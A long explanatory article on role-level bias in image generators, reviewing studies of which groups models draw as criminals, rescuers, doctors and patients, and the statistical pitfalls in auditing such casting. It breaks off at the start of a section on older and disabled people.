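# Who image generators cast as helper, victim or wrongdoer

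## What a moral role in a picture is and how a generator fills it

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, GPT Image or Google's Nano Banana, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Researchers have studied social bias in these models for several years, mostly by counting who appears, such as how many of the doctors are women or how many of the faces have dark skin. Pictures of rescue, care and crime also show who acts, who suffers and who is to blame, and a model can link these roles to gender, skin tone or age even when every group appears often enough.

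The prompt "a person struggling in a river while someone on the bank reacts" doesn't specify either person's sex, age, skin tone or clothing, and "reacts" could mean wading in, phoning for help or standing there with a hand over the mouth. A novelist could leave these details open for pages, but a realistic picture has to give each person a particular appearance and show the one on the bank doing something.

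Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, explained why such gaps matter. In English, a writer can mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss's gender, but the picture has to show one. They expected a model to rely on correlations in its training data, so the boss might well be drawn as male. This was a position paper, and they measured no rates. They also pointed out that scenes imply things the text omits. A cake-cutting needs a knife, and a wedding needs at least two people. By the same reasoning, a rescue needs a rescuer, even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

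### Four roles from two questions

A person in a scene of help or harm has one of four moral roles, depending on whether they act or are affected by what someone or something else does, and whether that action helps or harms.

| | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | Helper: gives aid, care or rescue | Wrongdoer: causes harm or breaks the law |
| **Undergoes** | Dependent: receives aid or care | Victim: suffers harm or is in danger |

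The grid comes from moral psychology. In *Dimensions of Moral Emotions*, Gray and Wegner (2011) crossed help and harm with "agent" (the doer of a moral act) and "patient" (the receiver) to get heroes, villains, victims and beneficiaries. They argued that each type draws its own emotions from onlookers: admiration for heroes, anger and disgust for villains, sympathy and sadness for victims, and relief for beneficiaries. Gray and Wegner did not study generated pictures, but if these affect viewers in the same way, a skew in casting would also skew who gets sympathy.

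The river scene fits the grid imperfectly. Nobody pushed the swimmer, so there is a victim but no wrongdoer, and once someone grips the swimmer's wrist, the swimmer is also a dependent. Someone who only watches from the bank falls outside all four cells. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven image models whose scenes include a riverside drowning, avoided this problem by labelling positions first and actions second. It labelled the person in crisis and the nearest bystander in each picture, then counted the bystander as helping only if some intervention was visible, such as reaching out, using rescue equipment or making a phone call.

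*Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) argues that morality takes two parties, and that people who see someone in one role find it hard to see the same person in the other. This is a reason to expect the cells to exclude one another. In one of the paper's seven studies, 69 people judged an accident in which Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Participants held Sam less responsible when he was 5 than when he was 25, and thought Roger felt more pain when Roger was the child. In another study, 83 people shared out imaginary pills. Those handing out pills that cause pain gave more to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to a teacher or a radiology technician, which suggests they saw people who do good as harder to hurt.

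The evidence since then is mixed. FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2018. People again held an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult, which is one of the theory's least surprising predictions. But *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which people credited harmful agents with less agency than neutral ones, contrary to what typecasting implies. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) also argues that the two-party picture is too narrow to cover either morality or its psychology. The grid still works as a labelling scheme, because a coder needs only to see who does what to whom. It is less certain that viewers cannot also see a figure drawn as a wrongdoer as a victim, which is the theory's stronger claim.

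People also associate moral roles with gender. Reynolds, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Man up and take it*, found that participants assumed a harmed person was female. Participants also took animated shapes that did harm for male and shapes that suffered it for female. Grigoreva and Tasimi (2025), in *Children's gendered expectations of moral parties*, put similar questions to 177 American children aged 5 to 10. Both boys and girls expected perpetrators to be boys, but they expected victims to be their own gender, so the stereotype of the male wrongdoer seems stronger than that of the female victim. These expectations may partly reflect real differences in who inflicts and who suffers harm, a possibility that *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* takes seriously. None of these studies involved an image model, but they make it plausible that the people who take, choose and caption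 pictures put such expectations into them.

Researchers who study news developed similar labels separately. In the Narrative Policy Framework, as Hobson, Ruths and Piper (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Taxonomy Free Character Role Labeling (TF-CRL) in News Stories*, heroes fix problems, villains cause them and victims suffer from them. To label these roles automatically, Gomez-Zara, Boon and Birnbaum (2017), in *Who is the hero and who is the villain?*, used the sentiment of words near a name, and Stammbach and colleagues (2022), in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3*, asked a language model. Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News*, split protagonist, antagonist and innocent into 22 finer roles across 1,378 articles in five languages. The three-part scheme does not cover everyone in pictures of care, since a patient whom a nurse is feeding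 is neither hero nor villain, and hardly a victim. Some versions of the framework add beneficiaries for a similar reason.

Roles are also harder to agree on than identities. In *IRON-Meme*, Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label political memes. Their agreement was 0.66 for the social identities shown and 0.53 for the narrative roles, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. Memes are often ironic, so roles should be easier to agree on in a plain picture of one person pulling another out of the water. But when a generator produces a lone face from the word "criminal", often only the prompt makes that person a wrongdoer.

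### From captions to a picture

Most of the models studied in the bias literature are diffusion models, which learn from captioned pictures, usually hundreds of millions taken from the web. During training, random noise is added to each picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. A neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the caption into lists of numbers, which are similar for phrases with related meanings. After enough training, the main network can remove noise from pictures that were not in its training data, using the caption as a clue to what they show.

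To generate a picture, the program runs the cleaning process on a field of pure noise, with no original picture to recover. A number called the random seed determines that starting noise. After the text encoder converts the prompt, the network estimates which part of the field is noise and the program removes some of it, often repeating this for dozens of steps. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. The rough layout tends to emerge before details such as faces and fingers. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same picture, but a new seed produces a different one. Some systems, such as Google's Parti, instead assemble a picture piece by piece, but they also choose at random among likely continuations.

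The generator forms the figure on the bank from the noise along with the mud and the water, with no separate step for casting. The figure takes a form that appeared with similar words in the training pictures.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined what those pictures contain. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million web images with captions, and they labelled almost 200 million figures in it. About 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Only 17% of the images with people showed both men and women. The captions seem to offer little information for learning roles, because they describe whole images rather than each person. A caption such as "dramatic river rescue", for example, doesn't identify the rescuer.

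The same team searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with those words 57% more often than their share of the collection would suggest, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. These associations do not show who the wrongdoer was, because a crime word can appear in the caption of a photograph of a suspect, a victim or an arresting officer.

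Such associations largely carry over into generated pictures for gender, at least in older models. Girrbach and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, both from 2022, draw people from thousands of social categories such as "sailor" and "client". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in LAION images whose captions used the same word. A straight-line fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with non-white people. They also kept only generated pictures with exactly one person, so the results are evidence about appearance. It is reasonable to guess that a model picks up who helps whom in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

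### Counting people and counting roles

Tang and colleagues define bias as a stable difference that emerges over repeated sampling. One picture of a man rescuing a woman is no evidence of bias, since another seed might reverse the roles. Even if a model draws men as rescuers in 7 pictures out of 10, the result means little, because a model with no preference would produce 7 or more about 17% of the time. The chance that it would produce 70 or more out of 100 is roughly 4 in 100,000.

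A generated person has no identity to ask about, so auditors record the gender, age and skin tone they perceive from the figure's appearance. Observers do not always agree on these traits.

An auditor can compute two easily confused quantities from those labels. P(group | role) is the share of people in a role who belong to a group, such as the fraction of helpers who are men. P(role | group) is the share of people in a group who have a role, such as the fraction of men who are helpers.

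Now imagine 100 pictures, each with one helper and one dependent, and two groups, A and B.

| | Helpers | Dependents | All people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Group B** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A model might generate 100 pictures that each show one person from group A and one from group B, with A helping in 90 of them and B in the other 10. An audit that counts people finds 100 from each group. If its reference distribution, meaning the group shares it treats as unbiased, is equal shares, the model passes because it has no appearance-level bias, or skew in who appears. But A supplies 90% of the helpers, and a member of A has a 90% chance of being one, against 10% for a member of B. This is role-level bias, a skew in how roles are divided between groups, whatever their share of the people shown.

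In this example P(A | helper) and P(helper | A) are both 90%, but only because the two groups are the same size and half of all the people are helpers. In general the two are linked by

P(group | role) = P(role | group) × P(group) / P(role).

Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 people and 75 of the 100 helpers belong to A. Half the members of each group are then helpers, 75 of 150 in A and 25 of 50 in B. A makes up 75% of the helpers only because it makes up 75% of the people in the pictures. An auditor who reported only A's share of the helpers would mistake a difference in how often the groups appear for favouritism in the roles they are given.

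The wording of the prompt affects which quantity an audit can estimate. A blank prompt names no demographic group, so the model determines both the people and their roles, and the auditor can count how often each group appears in each role. A controlled prompt specifies a person's group but not their behaviour, so the auditor can directly measure how often each group is shown helping. Tang and colleagues used both kinds. A group's rate of helping may differ between them because naming the group changes the prompt. For example, women may be shown helping more or less often when the prompt asks for a woman than when the model depicts one without being asked.

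## Who is drawn when the prompt names a criminal

Much of the evidence on how text-to-image models depict wrongdoers comes from prompts that simply name one, such as "an inmate" or "a thug". These prompts specify the person's role but leave their appearance to the model.

### Stable Diffusion in 2022 and 2023

The best-known test is Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Reporters had Stable Diffusion draw 5,100 images, 300 each for seven well-paid jobs, seven badly paid jobs, and "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They averaged the colour of the facial skin in each image and matched it to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin pigmentation. They counted types 1 to 3 as lighter skin and types 4 to 6 as darker.

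Bloomberg found that more than 80% of the people Stable Diffusion drew for "inmate" had darker skin, compared with 70% of fast-food workers, 68% of social workers, and fewer than 20% of chief executives and lawyers. Inmates had the highest share, but the shares for badly paid jobs were not far below. Social workers are also helpers, so Stable Diffusion had not simply linked dark skin to wrongdoing. Bloomberg gave no percentage for "terrorist" but described the images as showing men with dark facial hair, often in head coverings.

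Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had already reported a similar depiction of terrorists in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). They gave Stable Diffusion the words "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten descriptors, generated 100 images for each and examined them by eye. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark skin and stereotypically Black features, and "an illegal person" produced brown faces. They calculated shares for occupations but not for these descriptors, so the paper describes the typical face but not how often it appeared.

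Rewording the prompt helped little. Adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied images of software developers and flight attendants, but another 100 images of terrorists still had the features that the team associated with Middle Eastern men. The team guessed that the model treated "diverse" as meaning different from a white American default. Many images for "a white terrorist" still had long beards.

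The captions in LAION-400M offer a partial explanation. In images whose captions contained crime words, Girrbach and colleagues found large excesses of Middle Eastern and Black people, and smaller excesses of Southeast Asian people (20%), Latino people (19%) and South Asian people (13%). But they pooled the crime words, so their figures cannot explain why "thug" and "terrorist" produced different faces.

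Both tests covered models from 2022 and 2023, so the 80% figure can't be taken as a fact about today's image generators.

### Newer papers, mostly older models

Later papers have better measurements, but many test Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, or its successor SDXL, from 2023. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, used both, along with version 2.1. They generated 50 images per model of each of 93 stigmatized identities from a psychological taxonomy. In every prompt, they asked for a front-facing photo with a neutral background in daylight. This improved on Bloomberg's method, because an average skin colour also depends on the lighting, and pictures of inmates may well be more dimly lit than pictures of chief executives.

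Wilson and colleagues measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), with 60 as the boundary between light and dark skin. The average for the stigmatized identities fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in SDXL (about 13.5%). But the average for prompts that mentioned no stigma also fell, from 66.8 to 58.3 (about 13%), so most of the change came from SDXL drawing people with darker skin in general.

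The paper's results show little about criminals specifically. A criminal record, drug dealing, gang membership, parole and sex offending all fall into a group of 20 identities called "Other", together with divorce, teenage parenthood and having been raped, so the group's average mixes wrongdoers with victims and people who are neither. In SDXL, the group's skin tone averaged 55.1, about three points darker than that of people with no stigma. The identity "working class or poor" averaged 38.1, so poverty had a much larger effect than the "Other" group. SDXL also varied skin tone less than version 1.5 did. Within the "Other" group, the typical colour difference from a prompt's average fell from 8.95 to 4.82, and viewers can barely see differences below 5.

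*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Flux-1, a model from 2024, on 160 topics with at least 50 images each, which people then labelled. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, 98% of the terrorists looked Middle Eastern. For Flux-1, the paper's text puts the share above 90%, but its table lists 67% Middle Eastern and 33% white. Both models drew every terrorist as male.

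The Flux-1 figure of 67% is also uncertain because it may leave out some images. The model's percentages for the other political labels, such as "fascist" and "communist", are all multiples of 5, as they would be if each were based on 10 or 20 images, but 67% can't come from either number. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) found that Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the terrorist in a mask, which hid any ethnic background. If Porikli and Porikli had to discard masked faces as unclear, their 67% describes only the terrorists whose faces were visible.

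They also tested actions, which are closer to roles than labels are. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's images, 45% of the people shown in negative actions such as fighting were Black, compared with 16% in positive actions such as studying. In Flux-1 the shares were similar, at 15% for negative actions and 18% for positive ones. Both models showed men more often in negative actions than in positive ones, though the gap was smaller in Flux-1. Men made up 87% of the people in negative actions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% in Flux-1, compared with about half in positive actions in both models.

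Schneider and Hagendorff (2025), in *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, found a similar difference between older and newer models. They tested the ten most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on two popular sites as of June 2024, running each prompt 20 times per model. A classifier labelled about 25% of the people in gang-violence images as Black, about twice the 12% across all images. The paper describes these images as predominantly Black, although 25% is a minority. In gang-violence images from Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten models, 48% of the people were white and 0.42% were Black.

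This is weak evidence of progress on roles. When the prompts named good or bad traits, Flux-1 drew white people at least 98% of the time. A model that draws hardly any Black people will also draw few Black criminals, so its bias in who appears can hide any bias in which roles they are given.

### Median faces for felons and volunteers

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) had SDXL draw large batches of portraits for 40 labels, including criminal, charitable and marginal ones. They discarded faces that were turned or tilted and aligned the rest by the eyes. For each label, they took the median colour at every pixel to produce one blended face. Software estimated the face's gender and emotion, and they matched its skin tone to the ten-step Monk scale, on which higher numbers are darker.

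| Label | Skin tone (1 to 10) | Predicted anger | Predicted happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 9 | 14% | 0% |
| Felon | 8 | 80% | 0% |
| Gang member | 8 | 57% | 0% |
| Refugee | 8 | 28% | 0% |
| Activist | 8 | 23% | 0% |
| Volunteer | 7 | 0% | 73% |
| Philanthropist | 7 | 0% | 83% |
| Social worker | 5 | 4% | 0% |

The faces generated for "felon", "refugee" and "activist" have the same skin tone, although a felon is a wrongdoer, a refugee usually appears as a victim or dependent, and activists are in the paper's "benevolent" group. Their expressions differ more, with the software classifying the felon as angry and the other two as mainly sad, while the volunteer and the philanthropist were smiling. All six criminal labels produced a man's face, but 34 of the 40 labels overall did too, so the male felon is weak evidence of a link between men and crime in the images.

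Ding and colleagues sorted the labels into five groups: white-collar, blue-collar, marginalized, criminal and benevolent. Group membership explained 59% of the variation in skin tone between portraits. They also found that darker portraits tended to get higher anger scores. They acknowledge that such tools may be biased, so the scoring software could account for some of this pattern. Skin tone cannot fully explain the anger scores, though, because the convict is darker than the felon but scored far lower.

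The blended faces also don't show how much the originals varied. The median falls among the dark faces whether 60 or 95 in 100 are dark, so the portraits show the direction of a skew well but are a poor guide to its size.

### Commercial models and refusals

A model can also refuse to draw a criminal. Schneider and Hagendorff saw no refusals from the ten downloadable models they tested, even for violent and sexual prompts. Commercial services usually have more safeguards, but these do not reliably apply to prompts about criminality.

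In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image. They supplied AI-generated faces and asked for edits that made the person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or white, and either "with a criminal record" or "without a criminal record". They told the models not to add text, signs or mugshot styling. In a second version, they said the image was for a thriller whose character would turn out to be innocent or to have a criminal record. Both models complied with more than 97% of the requests.

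The team then trained an image classifier to tell the "criminal" faces from the "innocent" ones. If the instruction had made no difference to the faces, the classifier's accuracy would have been about 50%. It was 86% and 87% on the two versions of the prompt for OpenAI's model, and 77% and 71% for Google's. When the team split faces from the same condition into two arbitrary halves, accuracy stayed near or below 50%. The models were therefore adding something visible to signify a criminal record. Whether it was a scowl, a scar, darker skin or something else can't be identified from the classifier's accuracy.

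OpenAI's model was more cautious about sexual orientation. When an edit combined a race with a sexual orientation, it refused between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces, while Google's model refused almost none. When the team showed either model two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, it refused more than 90% of the time. The models evidently have safeguards against inferring character from a face, but these did little to stop them from editing faces to look criminal.

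These prompts were controlled, so the results show that the models associate a certain appearance with criminals, but not whose face would appear if the prompt said only "a criminal". Other recent audits examined racial bias more generally. According to Ding and colleagues, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found a strong white default in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used places, occupations and surnames as prompts and compared the output of three models with public demographic data. It found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or Flux Schnell did. None of these studies provides a current equivalent of Bloomberg's inmate figure.

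### How many inmates should have dark skin?

Whether Bloomberg's figure of 80% for inmates with darker skin shows bias depends on the distribution it is compared with. The easiest one to apply gives each skin type an equal share. Three of the six Fitzpatrick types count as darker, so by that standard half the inmates should have darker skin, and Stable Diffusion exceeded that by more than 30 percentage points.

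Bloomberg, citing the Federal Bureau of Prisons, reported that people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. By that measure, too, 80% is far too high. The comparison is rough, though, because the bureau runs only the federal prisons and most American prisoners are in state ones. The bureau also records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic prisoner may count as white. Bloomberg also pointed out that race is not the same as skin tone.

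The article then offers a partial defence of the model. Stable Diffusion drew about five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one, and Black Americans are in state prisons at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. These ratios are not equivalent, because the first compares each group's share of the inmates, while the second compares the proportion of each group that is in prison.

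Suppose a town has 5,000 white residents and 1,000 Black residents, roughly the national ratio. If 10 white residents are in prison, their imprisonment rate is 0.2%. If the Black rate is five times as high, or 1%, then 10 Black residents are in prison, the same number as white residents. For there to be five Black prisoners for every white one, the Black rate would have to be 25 times the white rate. A fivefold difference in rates is a serious disparity, but it does not justify the generated pictures.

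Equal shares and Bloomberg's prison figures lead to the same conclusion about the inmates' skin tone, but for gender the choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier* reports that in Germany women are 18% of the people whom courts sentence but only 5.6% of those in jail. One reason for the gap is that some sentences are fines. If a model drew 10 women in 100 pictures of "a criminal", that would be 40 too few by equal shares, 8 too few by the sentencing figure and about 4 too many by the jail figure.

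The choice between these comparisons should depend on the wording of the prompt. "Inmate" describes a legal status, so the prison population is a sensible comparison, and pictures that match it are accurate about prisons, whatever the reasons for that population's makeup. "Criminal" and "thief" describe conduct, which neither statistic measures. Both statistics depend on whom the police stop and charge, and prison figures also depend on how judges sentence. Bloomberg attributes part of the fivefold difference in imprisonment to racial bias in policing and sentencing. A model that drew "a criminal" to match the prison population would reproduce the effects of those decisions and present them as a picture of who commits crimes.

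Official statistics have no category for "thug", and for "terrorist" the figures depend on the country and period counted. Bloomberg cites a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The report attributed 23 deadly attacks on American soil since September 11, 2001 to radical Islamic extremists and nearly three times as many to far-right extremists.

Bianchi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some of these prompts are harmful in themselves, such as "the face of a poor person". A face can't show that someone is poor, so any image requires a dangerous assumption about how poor people look. The same reasoning applies to terrorists, and if it is right, no mix of faces would be correct. The masks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux images come closest to avoiding such assumptions. However, someone illustrating a crime novel still needs a face. Whether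 developers should deliberately diversify the wrongdoers their models draw is a separate question.

### A criminal with no victim

An image of a single labeled face shows whom a model draws as a criminal, but not whom it draws harming whom. Bloomberg's prompt asked for inmates, so everyone in that set is an inmate. P(role | group), the share of each skin-tone group drawn as inmates, is therefore 100% for both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and only P(group | role), the share of inmates in each group, can vary.

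The faces a model draws for a label such as "a thug" are therefore only indirect evidence of whom it would show committing a crime. A model could draw mostly dark-skinned men for that label and still, when asked for one man robbing another on a train, make the victim the darker man as often as the robber. Another model could draw a varied set of thugs but make the robber darker than his victim nearly every time, and a test of labelled faces would miss that bias.

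Prompts about fighting or gang violence at least produce images that show harm. But neither Porikli and Porikli nor Schneider and Hagendorff separated attackers from victims, so some of the Black people they counted in violent scenes may have been victims.

*Casting criminals* tested a better design on text. It gave ChatGPT and Claude 2,712 prompts, each with four characters who differed in nationality, religion, gender and migration background. The models wrote a crime story and identified the criminal, and both showed consistent demographic bias. This design makes the model choose among equally available characters. It also avoids much of the dispute over crime statistics, because if nothing in the prompt makes any character more suspicious, each should be the criminal about a quarter of the time. An equivalent test for pictures would put people from different groups in the same scene,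 ask for a crime without saying who commits it, and record who is shown committing it.

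## Who gives and who receives help in pictures of aid and medicine

Pictures of aid and medicine usually show both the helper and the person being helped, so unlike a portrait of "an inmate", they can show who does what for whom. They also have a long history in photography, and critics had named the stock characters of charity appeals well before image generators existed.

### Stock characters in real photographs

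One of these characters is the "white saviour", a white outsider, typically a doctor or volunteer, who rescues or cares for people of colour. Another is the "suffering subject", a victim who appears mainly as an example of pain or need. The two often share a picture, but a suffering subject can also be alone in the frame, which leaves the role of helper to the donor.

Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, trace both to the humanitarian industry and its colonial predecessors, whose pictures long paired a suffering African child with relief from an organisation and its volunteers. The convention is familiar enough that a blog, Humanitarians of Tinder, parodies it by collecting dating profiles whose owners pose in such scenes.

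Charani, Shariq and colleagues (2023), in *The use of imagery in global health*, studied how the organisations that set global health policy illustrate their reports. The idea came from teaching slides on antibiotic resistance. According to Charani and Mendelson (2023), in *People of colour*, a global health organisation sent the slides back with a photograph of Black women in traditional dress holding white candles. The women were Nigerians on their way to church, but the organisation said this was its standard imagery.

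The team collected 118 reports on vaccination and antibiotic resistance, published by 14 organisations between 2015 and 2022. The reports contained 1,115 images, 859 of which showed people. The team concluded that women and children from poorer countries were shown with less dignity, respect and power than those from rich countries, and found no evidence that the people in intrusive pictures had consented. Pictures from poorer countries tended to be candid shots of real patients, some of them in distress or being examined. Pictures from rich countries were often staged, with actors in spotless rooms.

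In a conference abstract, Shariq, Charani and colleagues reported that 81% of the 370 images with health workers included a person of colour, as did 91% of the 393 images with children. All-white medical staff were therefore about twice as common as all-white groups of children (19% against 9%). The bias that the team described was mainly in how the pictures portrayed people, and much less in who did the helping. This makes it less obvious that image generators learned the white doctor and the Black child from archives like this one.

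Policy reports may also be more restrained than fundraising appeals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many Global Charities Refrain From ‘Poverty Porn’ Imagery to Raise Money* (2021) describes a study of 320 fundraising photos that 32 large charities used in March 2017. The study found that many still distorted everyday life in poorer countries. Nobody outside the companies that make commercial image generators knows how many pictures of either kind were used to train them, so the link between these pictures and what the generators produce is plausible but unproven.

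### Asking for a Black doctor and a white child

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse these roles in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They used version 5.1, released that May, and published a commentary on the results in *The Lancet Global Health*. Most of their prompts were reversal prompts, which are requests for the less usual casting.

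Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) gives the fullest account of the numbers. The team gave Midjourney prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children", then tried more specific versions in which the doctors handed out food, vaccines or medicine. Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it failed when one prompt asked for both.

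| Request | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors caring for white children | Over 350 | Children almost always Black, doctors white in about 22 |
| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints, one showed a Black healer with a white child |
| HIV patient receiving care | 150 | 148 patients Black, 2 white |

Even in the single successful picture, the white child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces. *Perpetuating Prejudice*, a statement from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, where Peeters Grietens works, leaves this picture out and reports a failure rate of 100%, with dark-skinned patients in all of more than 300 attempts.

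Oxford's Ethox Centre describes Midjourney's output as hundreds of images of white saviours and Black suffering. But by Alenichev's own estimate, white doctors appeared in only about 6% of the doctor pictures. The typical failure was a Black doctor treating a Black child, where the doctor matched the prompt but the child did not.

That doesn't rule out role-level bias in the model. Suppose 350 pictures each showed one doctor and one child, and everyone was Black except 22 white doctors. White people would make up only 6% of the helpers. But every white person would be a helper, compared with 48% of the Black people, even though the prompt specified white people only as patients.

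Alenichev told reporters that this was not a rigorous study, and the team kept changing the wording in search of a prompt that worked. This hardly weakens the claim that Midjourney 5.1 could not follow the instruction, because the team tried hundreds of times to get the picture and almost never did. But the 6% is little evidence of how often the model would have drawn a white doctor for users who were not trying to get that same picture.

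The HIV prompt is different because it names no group. Most people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so equal shares would be a poor reference distribution. But millions of people elsewhere have the virus, and a set of patients that is 99% Black leaves out nearly all of them.

### Later versions

Newer versions of Midjourney seem to do better, though nobody has published a count. A contributor to *Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?* (2025), an article from Bond, the British network of aid organisations, reran three of the 2023 prompts in October 2024. Two asked for a traditional African healer treating white children. The contributor reports "measurable improvement" and shows examples, but gives no figures.

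Sadki (2026), *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, reports that Alenichev presented further Midjourney experiments at a panel in February 2026. A simple request for Black African doctors helping sick white children still failed. A complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but over successive rounds of generation the doctor turned white and the children turned Black. Sadki doesn't give the Midjourney version or the number of attempts. If the pattern holds up, one correct picture is weak evidence that a model no longer defaults to white helpers and Black patients, and an audit would need to follow a picture through several edits.

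In December 2025, the Guardian reported on pictures that Google's Nano Banana Pro made from the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". Over tens of runs, all but two pictures showed a white woman among Black children. Some also carried the logos of real charities, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Google replied that some prompts can challenge the tool's guardrails and that it was still refining its safeguards.

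This prompt is closer than the 2023 ones to what a charity worker might type. It also doesn't specify the volunteer's race, so the white woman came from the model. The children's skin colour is unsurprising given the location. Most people who volunteer to help children in Africa are African, and a model that reflected this would have drawn African volunteers more than twice, even though "volunteer" and "Africa" together could suggest someone who has flown in, and many such people are white. The phrase "tens of runs" is too vague to give a rate, because two exceptions would be 10% of 20 runs but about 2% of 90. Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* page now presents that newer version as the company's best image model.

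### Patients and doctors, one at a time

In pictures that don't involve Africa or charity, generators have drawn patients as white by default. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,060 pictures made with four commercial generators in February and October 2024. Each prompt was "Photo of the face of a patient with" followed by one of 29 diseases. Two raters judged each picture independently and agreed closely on sex and on race or ethnicity, and a third settled disagreements.

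White people made up 87% of the patients in images from Adobe Firefly, 78% from Midjourney, 68% from Microsoft's Bing Image Generator and 28% from Meta's Imagine. Across the diseases with reliable data, 20% of real patients worldwide are white. A hospital in Germany or the United States would need a different benchmark, but the first three generators would also exceed many national benchmarks.

Fifteen of the diseases, including HIV, tuberculosis and substance use disorder, carry a stigma. Wiegand and colleagues found no substantial over-representation of any non-white group in the pictures of these diseases, which suggests that the generators did not link stigma to dark skin. By contrast, nearly all the HIV pictures from 2023 showed Black patients. The older prompt asked for a patient "receiving care", which may have led the generators to imitate aid photography, while the newer one asked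 only for a face. Nobody has tested the two wordings side by side.

The patients' expressions don't fit the suffering-subject convention either. In three of the four generators, white patients looked sad, anxious or in pain more often than other patients. The researchers cautiously suggest that this could amount to greater empathy towards white patients. A pained face may invite sympathy in a medical leaflet and pity in a famine appeal, so the expression alone doesn't show whether a picture treats its subject well.

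Some generators also produced pictures of men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and women with prostate cancer. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that companies had added corrections for gender bias that applied regardless of the disease. The low share of white people in Meta's pictures may have a similar cause.

Generated pictures of people with cancer rarely show their care or present them as dependent on help. *Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI?* (2025), a study of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, found mostly white women and few hospital rooms, treatment machines or visible effects of illness unless the prompt asked for them. The study links this to the imagery of breast cancer campaigns.

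Changing one word in a prompt can change the apparent ethnicity of the doctors shown. In December 2025 Sati Heer-Stavert, a GP at the University of Warwick, asked ChatGPT for headshots of "an NHS", "a UK" and "a US" doctor in eight specialties each. According to the BMJ Group, which published the exercise in its Christmas issue, all eight NHS doctors appeared to be from an ethnic minority and all eight UK doctors appeared white. Yet the National Health Service employs most doctors in the UK, so the two prompts describe nearly the same people.

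The gap is too wide to be explained by chance, even in a sample of only 24 pictures. On the UK's register of specialists, 58% of doctors identify as white. If eight doctors were drawn at random from that workforce, all eight would be white about once in 78 tries, and none would be white about once in 1,000. Heer-Stavert suggests that pictures made with the "NHS" prompt may exaggerate what is distinctive about the health service's workforce. If so, they also show a stereotype, but one that casts people from ethnic minorities as helpers.

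Gender followed specialty just as strictly. The six women in the set were the obstetricians and paediatricians, and every other doctor was a man. In the UK, women hold just over 60% of specialist posts in those two fields, but they also make up 40% of specialists overall. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2025) compared generated doctors with the UK's specialist trainees and also found too few female surgeons and male obstetricians.

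None of these portraits shows a doctor and a patient together, so they have the same limit as the portraits of inmates. The Midjourney and Nano Banana pictures are looser evidence, but they do show who is helping whom.

### Older and disabled people

Another common worry is that generators show older and disabled people as passive recipients of care. The evidence for this is weaker than one would expect from the number of papers.

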